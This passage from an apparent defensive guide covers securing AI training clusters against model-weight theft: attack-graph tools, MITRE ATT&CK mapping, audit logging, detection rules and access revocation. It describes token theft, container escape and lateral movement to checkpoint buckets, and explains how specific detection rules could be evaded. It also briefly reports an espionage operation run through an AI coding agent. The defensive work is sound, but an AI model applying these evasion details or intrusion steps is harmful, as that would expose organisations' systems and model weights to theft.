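Two other measures take less work. The clean-up job could move some old checkpoints to a folder that the training role can't read or overwrite, instead of deleting them. This protects those checkpoints from theft and damage, although a thief probably wants the newest checkpoint most. The administrator can also make the bucket refuse requests from outside the company's network and limit how fast training pods can send data to the internet. An intruder would then have to move the weights out through the cluster. With a limit of 100 megabits per second, the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example would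 take about 44 hours to copy instead of 27 minutes.

### Building the graph for a real cluster

Open-source tools can build much of this graph. KubeHound, which Datadog released in 2023, reads a cluster's objects from the API server, identifies the attacks they permit and stores the results in a graph database. Fox, Terriac and Schweisguth (2023) report in *KubeHound* that the tool can collect data from a cluster of 100,000 containers in under five minutes and build the graph in under 30.

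The raw output can be overwhelming. In Fox and colleagues' example, a cluster with 1,982 containers had 66,984 paths to cluster-admin or an equivalent role. Counting containers with the same name only once reduced this to 771. This would make a large difference in a training cluster too, because a job with 500 identical workers would repeat each path 500 times.

Fox and colleagues also measured the effect of a single fix, which prevented intruders from finding tokens by guessing the names of secrets. It removed 16 of the 18 paths that began at a public service and about 13% of all paths in the cluster. An intruder could still use either of the two remaining paths from public services. Path counts are useful for comparing fixes, but the administrator should finish by checking whether any path is left.

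KubeHound users often start from services that are open to the internet. A training pod may not expose any, so the administrator should start from the pod itself. When Fox and colleagues did this for a compromised job scheduler, they found no path to cluster-admin but two ways to get from the container to a node. Following the possible moves from there narrowed the investigation from 300 different containers to 14.

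Other tools read the cluster in a similar way:

- IceKube has 25 attack techniques and accepts other targets besides cluster-admin. Gupta, in *IceKube*, searches for every account and pod that can reach one particular secret.
- Kubesplaining works from a saved snapshot of the cluster, so the analyst doesn't need cluster credentials.
- K8sAttackMap ranks choke points, the points that an administrator can harden to break the most paths. As the counterexample above shows, working down such a ranking doesn't always find the best set of fixes.
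- Bloodhound-Kube exports the cluster's graph to BloodHound, a program that security teams already use to map attacks on Windows networks.

For the cloud half, SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a tool that reads an AWS account and also exports to BloodHound. The tool calculates what each identity can do after all the relevant policies apply. In one example, a role's own policy seems to let it pass a powerful role to new software, but a separate limit on the role blocks this, so AWSHound doesn't draw the link. One run covered more than 500 accounts and produced about 10.5 million links in around 15 minutes.

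| Link | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| 1 | AWSHound shows which roles a cluster's workloads can use, but not the service accounts themselves |
| 2 and 4 | AWSHound, with its storage collector turned on |
| 3 | A test from a pod, or Datadog's auditing toolkit |
| 5, 7 and 8 | A cluster tool such as KubeHound or IceKube |
| 6 | AWSHound, which links each machine to its role |
| 9 | The administrator adds it by hand |

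AWSHound's storage collector is off by default because it is usually the slowest. Without it, the graph would leave out the checkpoint bucket. AWSHound records reading and writing as separate links, so an administrator can check whether a supposedly write-only role can also read.

AWSHound and Bloodhound-Kube both export to BloodHound, so the administrator can load the AWS and Kubernetes data into one graph. The administrator then has to link each service account to its cloud roles, each node to its node role, and cluster-admin to every role that the cluster's workloads can use.

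### What the tools miss

The cluster tools mostly don't trace paths into the cloud account. In Fox and colleagues' version of KubeHound, the only targets are powerful Kubernetes roles, so it can't report a path to a bucket. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* lists workload identity and cloud permissions as future work and says the tool doesn't model network access in depth. SpecterOps says AWSHound never connects to the Kubernetes API. An administrator who runs only a cluster tool on the invented cluster could therefore miss paths 1-2 and 3-4, the two shortest routes to the weights.

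Default settings can hide links too. *Kubesplaining* (2026) explains that the tool leaves out findings about the `kube-system` namespace, on the grounds that administrators can't change what runs there without breaking the cluster. But storage drivers often run in that namespace, so link 8 might not appear, even though administrators can sometimes narrow the drivers' roles. The tool also lowers the severity of paths with three or more steps and by default doesn't look beyond five steps. The administrator should run it once with no exclusions and compare the result with the default report.

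Some links depend on information that the tools don't collect:

- **The contents of secrets.** IceKube deliberately doesn't store them. It can show that the storage driver's account can read a secret, but not that the secret holds a cloud key or the password to another cluster.
- **Keys inside container images.** An older survey by Wiz found that about 40% of cloud environments with managed Kubernetes had at least one pod with a long-term cloud key in its image.
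- **Startup scripts.** Datadog Security Labs notes that an EKS node role can read the setup data of other machines in the account, which often contains passwords or keys. AWSHound doesn't collect this data.
- **Hidden administrators.** On EKS clusters that use the older login method, whoever created the cluster has permanent administrator rights that appear neither in the cluster's settings nor in the AWS API. Datadog Security Labs found that the only way to identify this person or program was to look up the cluster's creation in CloudTrail. If it was an automated deployment role, anyone who can use that role can take over the control plane.
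- **Unknown flaws.** No tool can draw a link for a kernel flaw that nobody has reported. The administrator can allow for one by adding a link from every pod to root on its node, then checking which paths appear.

The tools also detect only the techniques that someone has programmed them to detect. Gupta says consultants kept finding EKS clusters where an account could edit the settings object that maps AWS roles to Kubernetes groups. An intruder could use that access to become an administrator, but such objects usually seem harmless, and IceKube reported the path only after the consultants added it.

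Tools can also draw links that wouldn't work. Some AWS permissions depend on details known only when someone makes a request, such as the caller's network address. SpecterOps chose to keep links that depend on these permissions, so AWSHound's paths are possibilities that still need testing. AWSHound also records permission to use an encryption key separately from permission to read a bucket, so a role that it shows reading an encrypted bucket may be unable to decrypt the weights.

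### Testing a predicted path safely

A path in the graph shows what an intruder could do, and the administrator should confirm it before spending weeks on a fix. Testing each link separately is safest, because running the whole attack would give the tester a working cluster-admin token and could interrupt other teams' jobs.

1. **Start with questions that change nothing.** The API server can report whether an account has a permission, and AWS has a simulator that does the same for one action at a time. For link 5, the administrator can submit a privileged pod as `trainer` in dry-run mode, which also tests the admission rules.
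2. **Use harmless targets.** For links 2 and 4, the administrator can put a small file of random data in another run's folder and try to read it with each role. For link 8, they can create a secret with a worthless value next to the real one and read it as the storage driver. The real secret's type and account name should show what it would unlock.
3. **Take over only a node that nobody needs.** Links 6 and 7 require root, so the administrator should test them in a disposable cluster with the same settings, or on a node with no other team's pods. KubeHound's documentation includes sample vulnerable pods, which are useful for checking that the tool finds a link. They should never run in production.
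4. **Check the logs.** Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tested risky permissions by using them in a controlled environment under the relevant service accounts, and counted a permission as used only if the audit log confirmed it. They warn that a successful request may not prove what it seems to. An account that creates a role binding, for example, hasn't necessarily used the `bind` permission, because it may already have had every permission in the role.
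5. **Repeat the test after the fix.** The same request should now fail, and the job should still be able to save a checkpoint and restart from it.

The administrator should tell the on-call security staff about the tests beforehand and delete the test objects afterwards. The administrator should also protect the graph, which lists ways to attack the cluster, and redraw it after each major upgrade.

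## Assigning MITRE techniques to each step

An attack graph describes one cluster in terms specific to that cluster. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, based on real-world observations. If an administrator gives each link in the graph an ATT&CK technique number, they can look up MITRE's recommended defences and check whether the security team has a detection rule for that step.

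### Tactics, techniques and mitigations

A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as Credential Access or Lateral Movement. A technique is a way of achieving it and has a number, such as T1552 for Unsecured Credentials. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques, such as T1552.005, which is taking credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service. A mitigation, such as M1018 for User Account Management, is a measure that can prevent a technique from working.

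MITRE arranges the techniques in a matrix with a column for each tactic. The current version, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 44 mitigations in the Enterprise part, which includes containers and cloud services. Most entries also have a detection strategy with one or more analytics, which describe signs of the technique on a particular platform. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that MITRE introduced detection strategies in version 18.

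MITRE also has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but don't fully cover the attack paths AI introduces. All nine links in the example are ordinary steps against Kubernetes and a cloud account, so ATT&CK suits them better.

### The nine links

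The table gives the technique or techniques for each link, with the most useful of the mitigations that MITRE lists.

| Link | From and to | Technique | Most useful mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job to federated role | T1528 Steal Application Access Token, then T1550.001 Application Access Token | M1036: restrict where tokens work |
| 2 | Federated role to whole bucket | T1530 Data from Cloud Storage, using T1078.004 Cloud Accounts | M1018: give storage access only to identities that need it |
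| 3 | Job to node role | T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API | M1035: block the address with a firewall on the node |
| 4 | Node role to whole bucket | T1530, using T1078.004 | M1018, as for link 2 |
| 5 | Job to root on a node | T1610 Deploy Container, then T1611 Escape to Host | M1026: forbid privileged containers |
| 6 | Root on a node to node role | T1552.005 | M1042: turn off the metadata service, which is rarely practical |
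| 7 | Root on a node to storage driver's service account | T1528 | M1018: reduce the account's permissions |
| 8 | Storage driver's service account to cluster-admin | T1552.007 Container API, then T1550.001 | M1018: avoid wildcards and cluster-wide bindings |
| 9 | Cluster-admin to whole bucket | T1610, T1528, T1550.001, T1078.004 and T1530 | M1018: limit who has cluster-admin |

In Link 1, the intruder reads the job's federation token and exchanges it for the cloud role's credentials. To counter the use of stolen tokens, MITRE recommends restricting tokens to expected contexts, for example with AWS rules that reject credentials used from outside a known network. This helps if the intruder copies the credentials elsewhere, but it doesn't stop requests from the pod itself.

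**Links 2 and 4** are both T1530 because the intruder reads the bucket with a valid cloud role. MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019) recommends blocking access to storage except for the applications, users and services that require it (M1018). This means limiting the federated role to `run7`'s folder for link 2 and removing storage access from the node role for link 4. The US agencies NSA and CISA (2024) also paired T1530 with M1018 in their cloud security guidance, and with M1022, which covers permissions on the stored files.

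MITRE lists three mitigations for the theft of credentials from the metadata service, any of which can help with link 3: disabling unnecessary or insecure metadata services, filtering network traffic, and using a firewall on the machine. The mitigation for link 6 is a narrower node role, which MITRE recommends under a different technique, T1078.004.

**Link 5.** The intruder creates a privileged pod (T1610) and uses it to get out to the node (T1611). Peirates, an open-source tool for testing Kubernetes security, can do this by starting a pod that mounts the node's file system. MITRE's *Deploy Container* (2021) recommends checking container images before they run, but a privileged pod may use an image the company has approved. MITRE's *Escape to Host* (2021) is more useful here because it recommends Pod Security Standards that prevent privileged containers. If the intruder uses a kernel flaw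 instead, T1610 no longer applies and the relevant mitigation for T1611 is M1051, installing security updates.

**Link 7.** Reading the storage driver's token on the node is T1528. MITRE recommends turning off automatic mounting for pods that don't need a token, but the driver needs one, so the administrator has to reduce the driver's permissions. At Hugging Face, the agents requested the driver's tokens from the API server instead of reading them on the node. T1550.001 describes something similar on AWS and Google Cloud, where an attacker requests a short-lived token with another account's privileges. MITRE advises disabling such requests where possible, but a kubelet has to make them for the pods on its node.

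**Link 8.** The driver's account reads secrets through the Kubernetes API, which is T1552.007. Using the cluster-admin token found among them is T1550.001. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2021) advises against wildcard permissions and against adding users to `system:masters`, the group Hugging Face had put its connector in. It also recommends RoleBindings over ClusterRoleBindings.

T1098.006, Additional Container Cluster Roles, covers adding permissions to an account. It doesn't fit link 8, where the intruder gains a more powerful role by finding a token that already has the permissions. It would apply if the driver's account could create a binding to cluster-admin, or if the intruder later added one to keep their access. MITRE's mitigation is to prevent accounts with few privileges from granting permissions or changing cluster roles.

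**Link 9** needs five MITRE technique numbers because the intruder starts a pod under another run's service account, takes the account's token, exchanges it, and reads the bucket with the resulting role. Someone who wants a detection rule for each action would do better to split the link into separate steps.

### Reading a token and using it

Reading a pod's mounted token is T1528, *Steal Application Access Token*, and MITRE's entry uses it as an example. T1552.001, Credentials In Files, is also plausible because the token is a file and MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists containers as a platform for that entry. T1528 fits better because its entry specifically mentions service account tokens and includes turning off automatic mounting as a mitigation. T1552.001 suits a database password or cloud key left in a configuration file.

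Sending the stolen token to the API server is a separate step, T1550.001. It falls under MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, which covers tokens that an attacker uses in place of login credentials. The distinction matters for detection because the Kubernetes audit log records the use of the token but not the reading of a file inside a pod, which involves no request to the API server.

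MITRE's container analytic for T1528 looks for the retrieval of a token followed by unauthorised requests. A team whose rule detects only the requests could mark T1528 as covered and still miss a theft until the intruder uses the token. If the intruder uses it only to get cloud credentials, the rule might never fire.

Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix has a single entry for service account tokens, listed under Credential Access, Lateral Movement and Persistence, and maps it to T1528. Converting Microsoft's entries to ATT&CK numbers automatically would therefore lose the separate ATT&CK number for using the token.

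### The exchange for cloud credentials

ATT&CK has no separate technique for exchanging a cluster token for cloud credentials, the second half of link 1. The closest is T1550.001, because the intruder uses a stolen token instead of logging in. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection Strategy for Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2025) supports this choice by listing `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`, the exchange's name in AWS's log, as a source of evidence for stolen service account tokens.

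T1078.004, Cloud Accounts, better fits what the intruder does next with the role. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) describes attackers who exploit misconfigured rules about which accounts can assume a role, so the technique could also cover the exchange, particularly if a wildcard in the trust policy made it possible. The security company Red Canary uses T1078.004 for most compromised cloud identities, and its *Cloud Accounts* explains that this is partly because ATT&CK offers no better option.

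MITRE doesn't cleanly separate T1550.001 and T1078.004 either, since it lists Peirates' use of stolen service account tokens under both. A third entry, Cloud Services under Lateral Movement, is a poor match because it covers the use of people's company logins that also work in the cloud.

The best technique ID can also depend on the cloud provider. On GKE, a pod requests its access token from the metadata proxy, so T1552.005 describes the intruder's action more closely. The same step may therefore need a different ID on each cloud, and recording the reason helps keep colleagues from mistaking the difference for an error.

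The gap probably reflects how MITRE chooses its entries. Microsoft's *The evolution of a matrix* (2021), on the origins of ATT&CK for Containers, explains that ATT&CK focuses on techniques seen in real attacks. MITRE left out some of Microsoft's own entries because only researchers had demonstrated them. None of the intrusion accounts discussed earlier includes the exchange in link 1. The administrator should still keep the exchange in the mapping and mark its technique number as the nearest fit.

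### Where the Containers matrix ends

MITRE publishes a smaller matrix for containers. As of version 19, MITRE's Containers matrix had ten columns, with the following numbers of techniques:

| Tactic | Techniques | Tactic | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 3 | Defense Impairment | 1 |
| Execution | 5 | Credential Access | 3 |
| Persistence | 7 | Discovery | 3 |
| Privilege Escalation | 6 | Lateral Movement | 1 |
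| Stealth | 4 | Impact | 5 |

There is no column for the Collection tactic, which includes reading data from a bucket, or for Exfiltration, which covers getting the data out. The only Lateral Movement technique is T1550, the parent of T1550.001. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) describes T1550 as using material such as tokens and password hashes to move between systems.

An administrator who uses only this matrix could map the example cluster's entire path to the control plane, 5-7-8, but none of the complete paths to the bucket. Each of those ends with T1530, which MITRE assigns to cloud and office services.

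| Technique | In the Containers matrix | In the cloud infrastructure (IaaS) matrix |
|---|---|---|
| T1528, T1550.001 | Yes | Yes |
| T1552.007, T1610, T1611 | Yes | No |
| T1552.005, T1078.004, T1530 | No | Yes |

Path 3-4, through the node role, uses only the three techniques in the last row, so it does not appear in the Containers matrix. The closest entry there is T1078.004's parent technique, which MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) applies to containers.

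The metadata service is also easy to overlook because MITRE labels the detection strategy for T1552.005 as IaaS, even though its description includes requests from containers. A Kubernetes team that filters out cloud entries would miss advice that applies to its pods. The simplest solution is to use the full Enterprise matrix and select both the IaaS and Containers platforms.

### Changes in versions 19 and 20

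MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that ATT&CK version 19, released on 28 April 2026, replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers hiding malicious activity, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or weakening security controls. The technique numbers for the nine links stayed the same, but older mappings may list some of these techniques under Defense Evasion.

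Old tactic numbers can also be misleading. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, Stealth now uses TA0005, which was previously the number for Defense Evasion. A rule that detects someone turning off audit logs may still be tagged TA0005, and a newer tool would then show it under Stealth when it belongs under Defense Impairment.

MITRE also reorganised T1562, Impair Defenses, so a rule that detects disabled logging may need a new technique number. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes how customers can find and update their own rules. Elastic's rule editor offers only version 19 entries, so someone who edits an old rule can't keep the earlier mapping.

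Some of MITRE's technique descriptions are out of date. The text of T1078.004 still refers to Defense Evasion. MITRE now lists T1610 only under Execution, but its description still mentions deploying containers to evade defences.

Rees writes in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* that version 20 added techniques related to AI, including prompt injection. MITRE's summary of the release mentions no changes to container techniques, but entries can change between major releases. For example, MITRE edited T1550.001 on 3 November, three weeks after version 20 came out. The mitigations above for T1528 and T1552.007 are from version 19, so administrators should compare them with the current entries before turning them into requirements.

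A mapping should record the version and the date. The 2024 guidance from NSA and CISA links each technique number to version 14, so a reader can still see the text the agencies relied on.

### From technique numbers to controls

MITRE's mitigations are a starting point for a list of controls, but many don't apply to a training job. The eight techniques in the table have 38 mitigation listings between them, covering 19 different measures. User training appears under two techniques, and so does multi-factor authentication, which a job can't complete when it restarts overnight. MITRE includes these measures because the same technique entries also cover stolen email accounts and office documents.

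M1018 appears most often, under five of the eight techniques. It includes turning off token mounting, removing wildcards and limiting access to a bucket, so an auditor learns very little from "M1018 implemented". The administrator should write the specific change next to the number, such as "the node role can't read `example-checkpoints`".

Companies that have to meet a security standard can check whether the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, has already mapped techniques to the standard's controls. Its *T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API* maps that technique to controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. One of these controls, on authorisation, is relevant, but another, on password management, does little against temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues automatically.

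These links can also be out of date or missing. For ATT&CK version 19.1, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1528 Steal Application Access Token* lists no security control, only a related term from VERIS, a vocabulary for describing incidents. Controls do exist, and MITRE recommends several in its own entry.

Published mappings of intrusions need the same care. Unit 42 discussed the Kubernetes attacks described earlier under two techniques, T1190 (exploiting a public application) and T1528 (stealing tokens). But the attackers at the cryptocurrency exchange also started a malicious pod, which would be T1610. A company that chose controls only for T1190 and T1528 could leave out the admission rules that might have stopped the pod.

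### Find gaps in detection

The mapping is most useful for the links that an administrator can't remove. Suppose the administrator has removed links 2, 4, 5 and 8 from the example cluster. Links 1, 6, 7 and 9 have to stay, and link 3 may remain because the training pods use host networking. The security team should then check that it can detect T1528, T1550.001 and T1552.005, which together cover links 1, 3, 6 and 7. Link 9 matters only if an intruder finds another way to become cluster-admin, and its first visible sign would be a new pod (T1610).

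ATT&CK mappings alone don't show how deep or good detection coverage is, according to a case study of 144 Windows detection rules described in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*. A second study, of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in how well the rules detect each one.

MITRE's analytics for this path show how that could happen in a training cluster. One for T1530 flags a spike in storage access from a new user or role, followed by a transfer to outside addresses. An intruder in `run7` would use a role that the job has used for weeks, so a rule that follows the analytic closely could miss them. The analytic for T1610 flags host networking, which many training pods legitimately use. A rule based on it would either produce constant false alarms or need an exception that an intruder could also use.

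For each step, the security team should record which log contains the evidence, when someone last tested the detection rule and whether it fired. If a step has a MITRE technique ID but no successful test, the team should count it as a gap.

### Likelihood, order and excessive permissions

A technique number doesn't indicate how likely a step is. MITRE lists several kinds of malware that query the metadata service, including one used by the group TeamTNT, but an administrator can't learn from these examples how often attackers try this or how often they succeed. The probabilities used to rank fixes in the previous section have to come from tests and incident data.

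Counting techniques is also a poor way to judge how dangerous an attacker is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes a state-sponsored spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with little human help. The operation used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and many medium-risk attackers used about as many. It was more dangerous because the AI chained the steps together and decided what to do next, which ATT&CK had no techniques for at the time. Anthropic chose the 832 banned accounts in its wider analysis because it had enough detail to map them, so they may not be typical of attackers in general.

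The matrix doesn't record which step has to come first, either. Its columns run roughly from entry to damage, but an intruder can skip some and return to others. In the example cluster, links 2 and 4 have the same technique numbers, although removing link 4 first reduces the risk more. Links 3 and 6 share T1552.005, but the firewall that blocks one doesn't affect the other. An administrator who marks T1552.005 as blocked after blocking the metadata address would hide the fact that link 6 is still open, so it is better to track each link's status.

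A technique number also can't show whether a permission is excessive. A job that resumes from its own checkpoint and an intruder who steals that checkpoint both read cloud storage with the same role. MITRE acknowledges this problem for stolen tokens, whose use can look much like a legitimate workflow. If the role can also read 19 other runs, the only ATT&CK technique for that access is still T1530. To find excess permissions, the administrator has to compare the role's policy with the folders the job needs.

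## Detecting misuse and revoking access

A request made with a stolen token looks much like a legitimate one, but its source address, the pod the token belongs to and the caller's next actions can reveal the misuse. Four kinds of record contain these details, and the large cloud providers disable several of them by default.

### Turn on the records

| Record | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
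| Kubernetes audit log | Off | On for changes, off for reads | Off |
| Runtime events: processes and file access in pods and on nodes | Off until the administrator enables a tool | Off until the administrator enables a tool | Off until the administrator enables a tool |
| Cloud identity log | On | On for changes, off for reads | On, but with limited retention |
| Reads of stored objects | Off | Off | Off |

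EKS takes a few minutes to deliver audit logs and does so on a best-effort basis, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*, so some entries may never arrive. On AKS, delivery can take up to 15 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Monitor and query Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) apiserver requests*. Microsoft also offers a cheaper version of the log that leaves out `get` and `list` requests, so an administrator who chose it would have no record of an intruder reading secrets.

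GKE has a similar gap. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* explains that requests to create, update or delete objects go to one log and reads go to another, the Data Access log, which is off by default according to Tenable's *Ensure That Cloud Audit Logging Is Configured Properly*. A default GKE cluster would record an intruder creating a pod but not listing the cluster's secrets. GKE doesn't log some requests at all, including a node's requests to read node objects, so an intruder with stolen node credentials could make those requests without appearing in either log.

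Only a runtime tool can record that someone has read a token file. For EKS, AWS's *EKS Runtime & Network Security* recommends enabling runtime monitoring in GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service.

The storage log is the most important record for investigating checkpoint theft. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't log reads and writes of individual objects by default and charges extra to do so. On Google Cloud, an administrator has to turn on the equivalent log, and the security tool Prowler checks whether it is on. Microsoft says Azure doesn't collect these logs until someone creates a diagnostic setting. Without the storage log, an investigator might be able to show that an intruder obtained the job's cloud role, but not whether they took the weights.

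AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can quickly produce thousands of log entries. A training run in which 512 workers each save a file every half hour would add at least 24,576 entries a day. The administrator can limit the cost by logging only the checkpoint bucket. AWS also suggests storing the log in a separate account, which makes it harder for an intruder to delete.

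The administrator should keep the audit log longer than the longest token lifetime. If tokens last a year, the record of who requested one may be a year old when someone needs it.

### Follow one token through the logs

The audit log records the token's identifier under `authentication.kubernetes.io/credential-id` when a program uses the token, and under `issued-credential-id` when the token is issued. If the requester also used a token, the Kubernetes project suggests repeating the search for that token, and so on until the investigator reaches the first identity in the chain. Entries for a pod's token also include the pod's name, its UID and the name of its node.

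The Kubernetes API token's identifier doesn't carry over to the cloud, because a job with federation has a separate token for the cloud provider, with its own identifier. The fields Mitiga found useful in CloudTrail include neither identifier, so for IRSA the investigator has to match the service account and the time instead. After the exchange, the investigator can link all later calls by the new access key's identifier.

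The invented timeline below continues the earlier example, in which an intruder copies a token from `run7-worker-0412` on 1 December. Here the cluster runs on EKS with IRSA, and `trainer` has few RBAC permissions.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Log | Link to the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | `gpu-node-118` requests a token for the pod | Kubernetes audit log | Identifier `5b0c7e52…` |
| 09:30:10 | A shell in the pod reads the token file | Runtime events | Pod name |
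| 09:30:40 | A caller asks for a list of `trainer`'s permissions | Kubernetes audit log | Identifier `5b0c7e52…`, pod name |
| 09:31:05 | The caller tries to list secrets, and the API server refuses | Kubernetes audit log | Identifier `5b0c7e52…`, pod name |
| 09:36:20 | A caller at 203.0.113.50, outside the cluster, exchanges a `trainer` token for the cloud role | CloudTrail | Service account, new access key |
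| 09:37 | The first read of a checkpoint file | CloudTrail, with object logging on | Access key |
| 10:04 | The last read, after 2 terabytes | CloudTrail, with object logging on | Access key |

The 09:36:20 entry is the weak point because hundreds of workers use `trainer`, and the entry doesn't show which of their tokens the caller exchanged. The investigator has to infer the connection from the timing and the caller's address, since this was the only exchange from outside the cluster.

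EKS Pod Identity removes most of this uncertainty because its session tags include the pod's name and UID. AWS passes these tags on if the workload switches to a role in another account. The session name is less reliable because, in an example from Datadog Security Labs, it contains only a shortened form of the pod's name.

GKE customers who manage their own signing keys through a feature called control plane authority can also trace a token from its identifier to the log entry for its issuance, and from there to the use of the signing key, as Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* describes. Google keeps the issuance entries for 400 days, slightly longer than a one-year token lasts.

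### Signals inside the cluster

Unit 42 lists service account tokens used from unusual addresses among the early signs of an intrusion. A detection rule can compare the address in the audit log with the node name in the pod's token. Deployment tools outside the cluster and pods whose traffic passes through a shared gateway will cause false alarms. The rule won't detect an intruder who stays in the pod.

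A burst of permission checks can indicate misuse. According to Elastic, the agents at Hugging Face queried the API server to find out what their stolen identity could do. Training workers rarely have a reason to run these checks, but administrators run them when reviewing permissions, and some Kubernetes operators run them at startup.

Refused requests are a related sign of misuse, though an administrator who has just reduced a role's permissions may also cause many of them. Elastic's rule *Kubernetes Denied Service Account Request via Unusual User Agent* (2022) therefore overstates the case in saying that a service account "should never send an unauthorized request to the API server". The rule fires only for an unusual user agent, the label with which a program identifies itself, so an intruder can evade it by copying a common one.

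Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* describes a rule for detecting requests for another service account's token, but it ignores requests from nodes and from every service account in `kube-system`. Excluding nodes makes sense because kubelets renew tokens so often. In a cluster with 1,000 nodes and ten pods on each, renewing every token after 48 minutes produces 300,000 requests a day. But the agents at Hugging Face used a node's identity to get the storage driver's tokens, so the rule would probably have missed that step, although Elastic recommends it for detecting similar intrusions.

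A separate rule could flag a node's token request if it comes from another machine's address or well before the pod's token is due for renewal. Kubelet restarts will cause some false alarms.

Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Access Followed by Kubernetes API Request* combines two logs and fires when an interactive process in a pod opens the token file and an API request with a token naming that pod follows within 60 seconds. Because the pod's name comes from the token, the rule works even if the intruder sends the request from another machine. An administrator debugging a pod can also trigger it.

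An intruder can avoid the rule by waiting a minute or by reading the file from a program that isn't interactive, such as the training script. The rule doesn't cover the separate file that holds the token for the cloud provider. It also searches only the last six minutes of logs, so the administrator should check that entries delayed by 15 minutes still match.

### Elastic's rule for federated sessions

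Elastic's *AWS Lateral Movement from Kubernetes SA via AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* covers the cloud side. A training job normally calls one or two cloud services, while an intruder exploring an account may call many. The rule works in three steps:

1. It collects every exchange of a service account token for an AWS role, plus 28 kinds of sensitive call by sessions with a role. Examples are listing users, reading secrets, creating access keys and turning off logging.
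2. It groups them by access key and source address.
3. It raises an alert if one group contains an exchange and at least three different actions within an hour.

The exchange counts as one of the three actions, so two others are enough to trigger the rule. A job that checks its own identity and fetches one password would trigger it, which may be why Elastic labels the rule noisy. Backup tools and security scanners can also trigger it. Elastic advises checking which role the workload should have and how much damage the calls could do.

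The rule leaves out reads and writes of S3 objects because normal jobs make so many. An intruder who already knows the bucket's name can therefore exchange the token and download every checkpoint, and the rule will count only one action.

| What the intruder does | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|
| Exchanges a copied token, lists buckets and reads a secret | Yes |
| Exchanges a copied token and downloads checkpoints | No, because the rule excludes object reads |
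| Copies cloud credentials from the pod and explores the account from elsewhere | No, because the exchange and the later calls have different addresses |
| Waits more than an hour before using a session | No, because the exchange is too old |
| Steals a role that uses EKS Pod Identity | No, because the exchange has a different name in the log |

Elastic's description also mentions the creation of machines, but the query doesn't include the call that starts them.

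The administrator needs a separate rule for the checkpoint bucket, based on the storage log. A training job usually reads its checkpoint only when it starts or resumes, so the rule can flag reads that don't follow the creation of new pods. Evaluation jobs read checkpoints at other times, but the rule can exempt them from this check if they have their own roles. Any read from outside the cluster's network should also raise an alert. An intruder could still hide a download by timing it to match a restart.

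### Revoke access in order

Each step below removes some of the intruder's access and leaves the rest in place.

| After this step | What may still work | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the pod | Copied service account tokens and cloud credentials | Tokens until they expire or someone deletes the pod; AWS credentials for up to 12 hours |
| Delete the pod or its service account | A copied federation token, at the cloud provider | Up to 24 hours with IRSA's default |
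| Block new exchanges and end cloud sessions | The node role's credentials | About six hours in Datadog's example |
| Replace the node role | Tokens signed with a stolen signing key | Until someone replaces the key |
| Replace the signing key | Cloud users, keys and permissions that the intruder created | Until someone removes them |

None of the steps recovers weights that the intruder has already copied.

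#### Isolate the pod and keep the evidence

AWS's *Incident response and forensics* recommends a network policy that blocks all traffic to and from the pod. If a training pod uses host networking, or the intruder may have root on the node, the administrator needs to isolate the whole machine with the cloud provider's firewall instead. The firewall rules in Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* block new connections, and removing the machine's external address also breaks existing connections to the outside.

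At the same time, the administrator should remove the service account's RBAC bindings, including those it gets through groups. Copied tokens then lose their permissions immediately, and the pod can stay in place for investigators.

Investigators can then record the running processes and open connections, copy the machine's memory and take a snapshot of its disks. AWS's guide puts isolation before evidence collection, but a post on the AWS security blog reverses the order. Isolation should come first if weights are at risk, because a GPU node can have 2 terabytes of memory, and copying it at 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes, as long as it would take to copy the model in the example.

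Automatic repairs can destroy the evidence. AWS recommends marking the node so that Kubernetes places no new pods there and enabling termination protection, which isn't available for spot instances. Google recommends removing the machine from its managed instance group, since the group might otherwise recreate it. In a training cluster, the administrator should also pause the job controller and any software that replaces faulty nodes.

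Google warns that an intruder who notices the response may delete data or workloads. If that risk is too high, Google suggests deleting the workload before investigating further.

#### Delete the pod or its service account

Kubernetes has no way to revoke a single token issued through the TokenRequest API. Deleting the pod invalidates only the tokens bound to it. If the intruder may have obtained other tokens for the same service account, the administrator should delete and recreate the account. The new account has a different UID, so the API server rejects every token issued for the old one. Every pod that uses the account then needs a restart, or at least a new token.

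Neither action affects the cloud provider. AWS checks the service account's name in a federation token but not its UID, so if the account is recreated under the same name, copied tokens can still be exchanged for AWS credentials until they expire.

A job controller may immediately replace a deleted pod with an identical one, so the administrator should fix the flaw that let the intruder in before allowing the job to restart.

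#### Block new exchanges, then end cloud sessions

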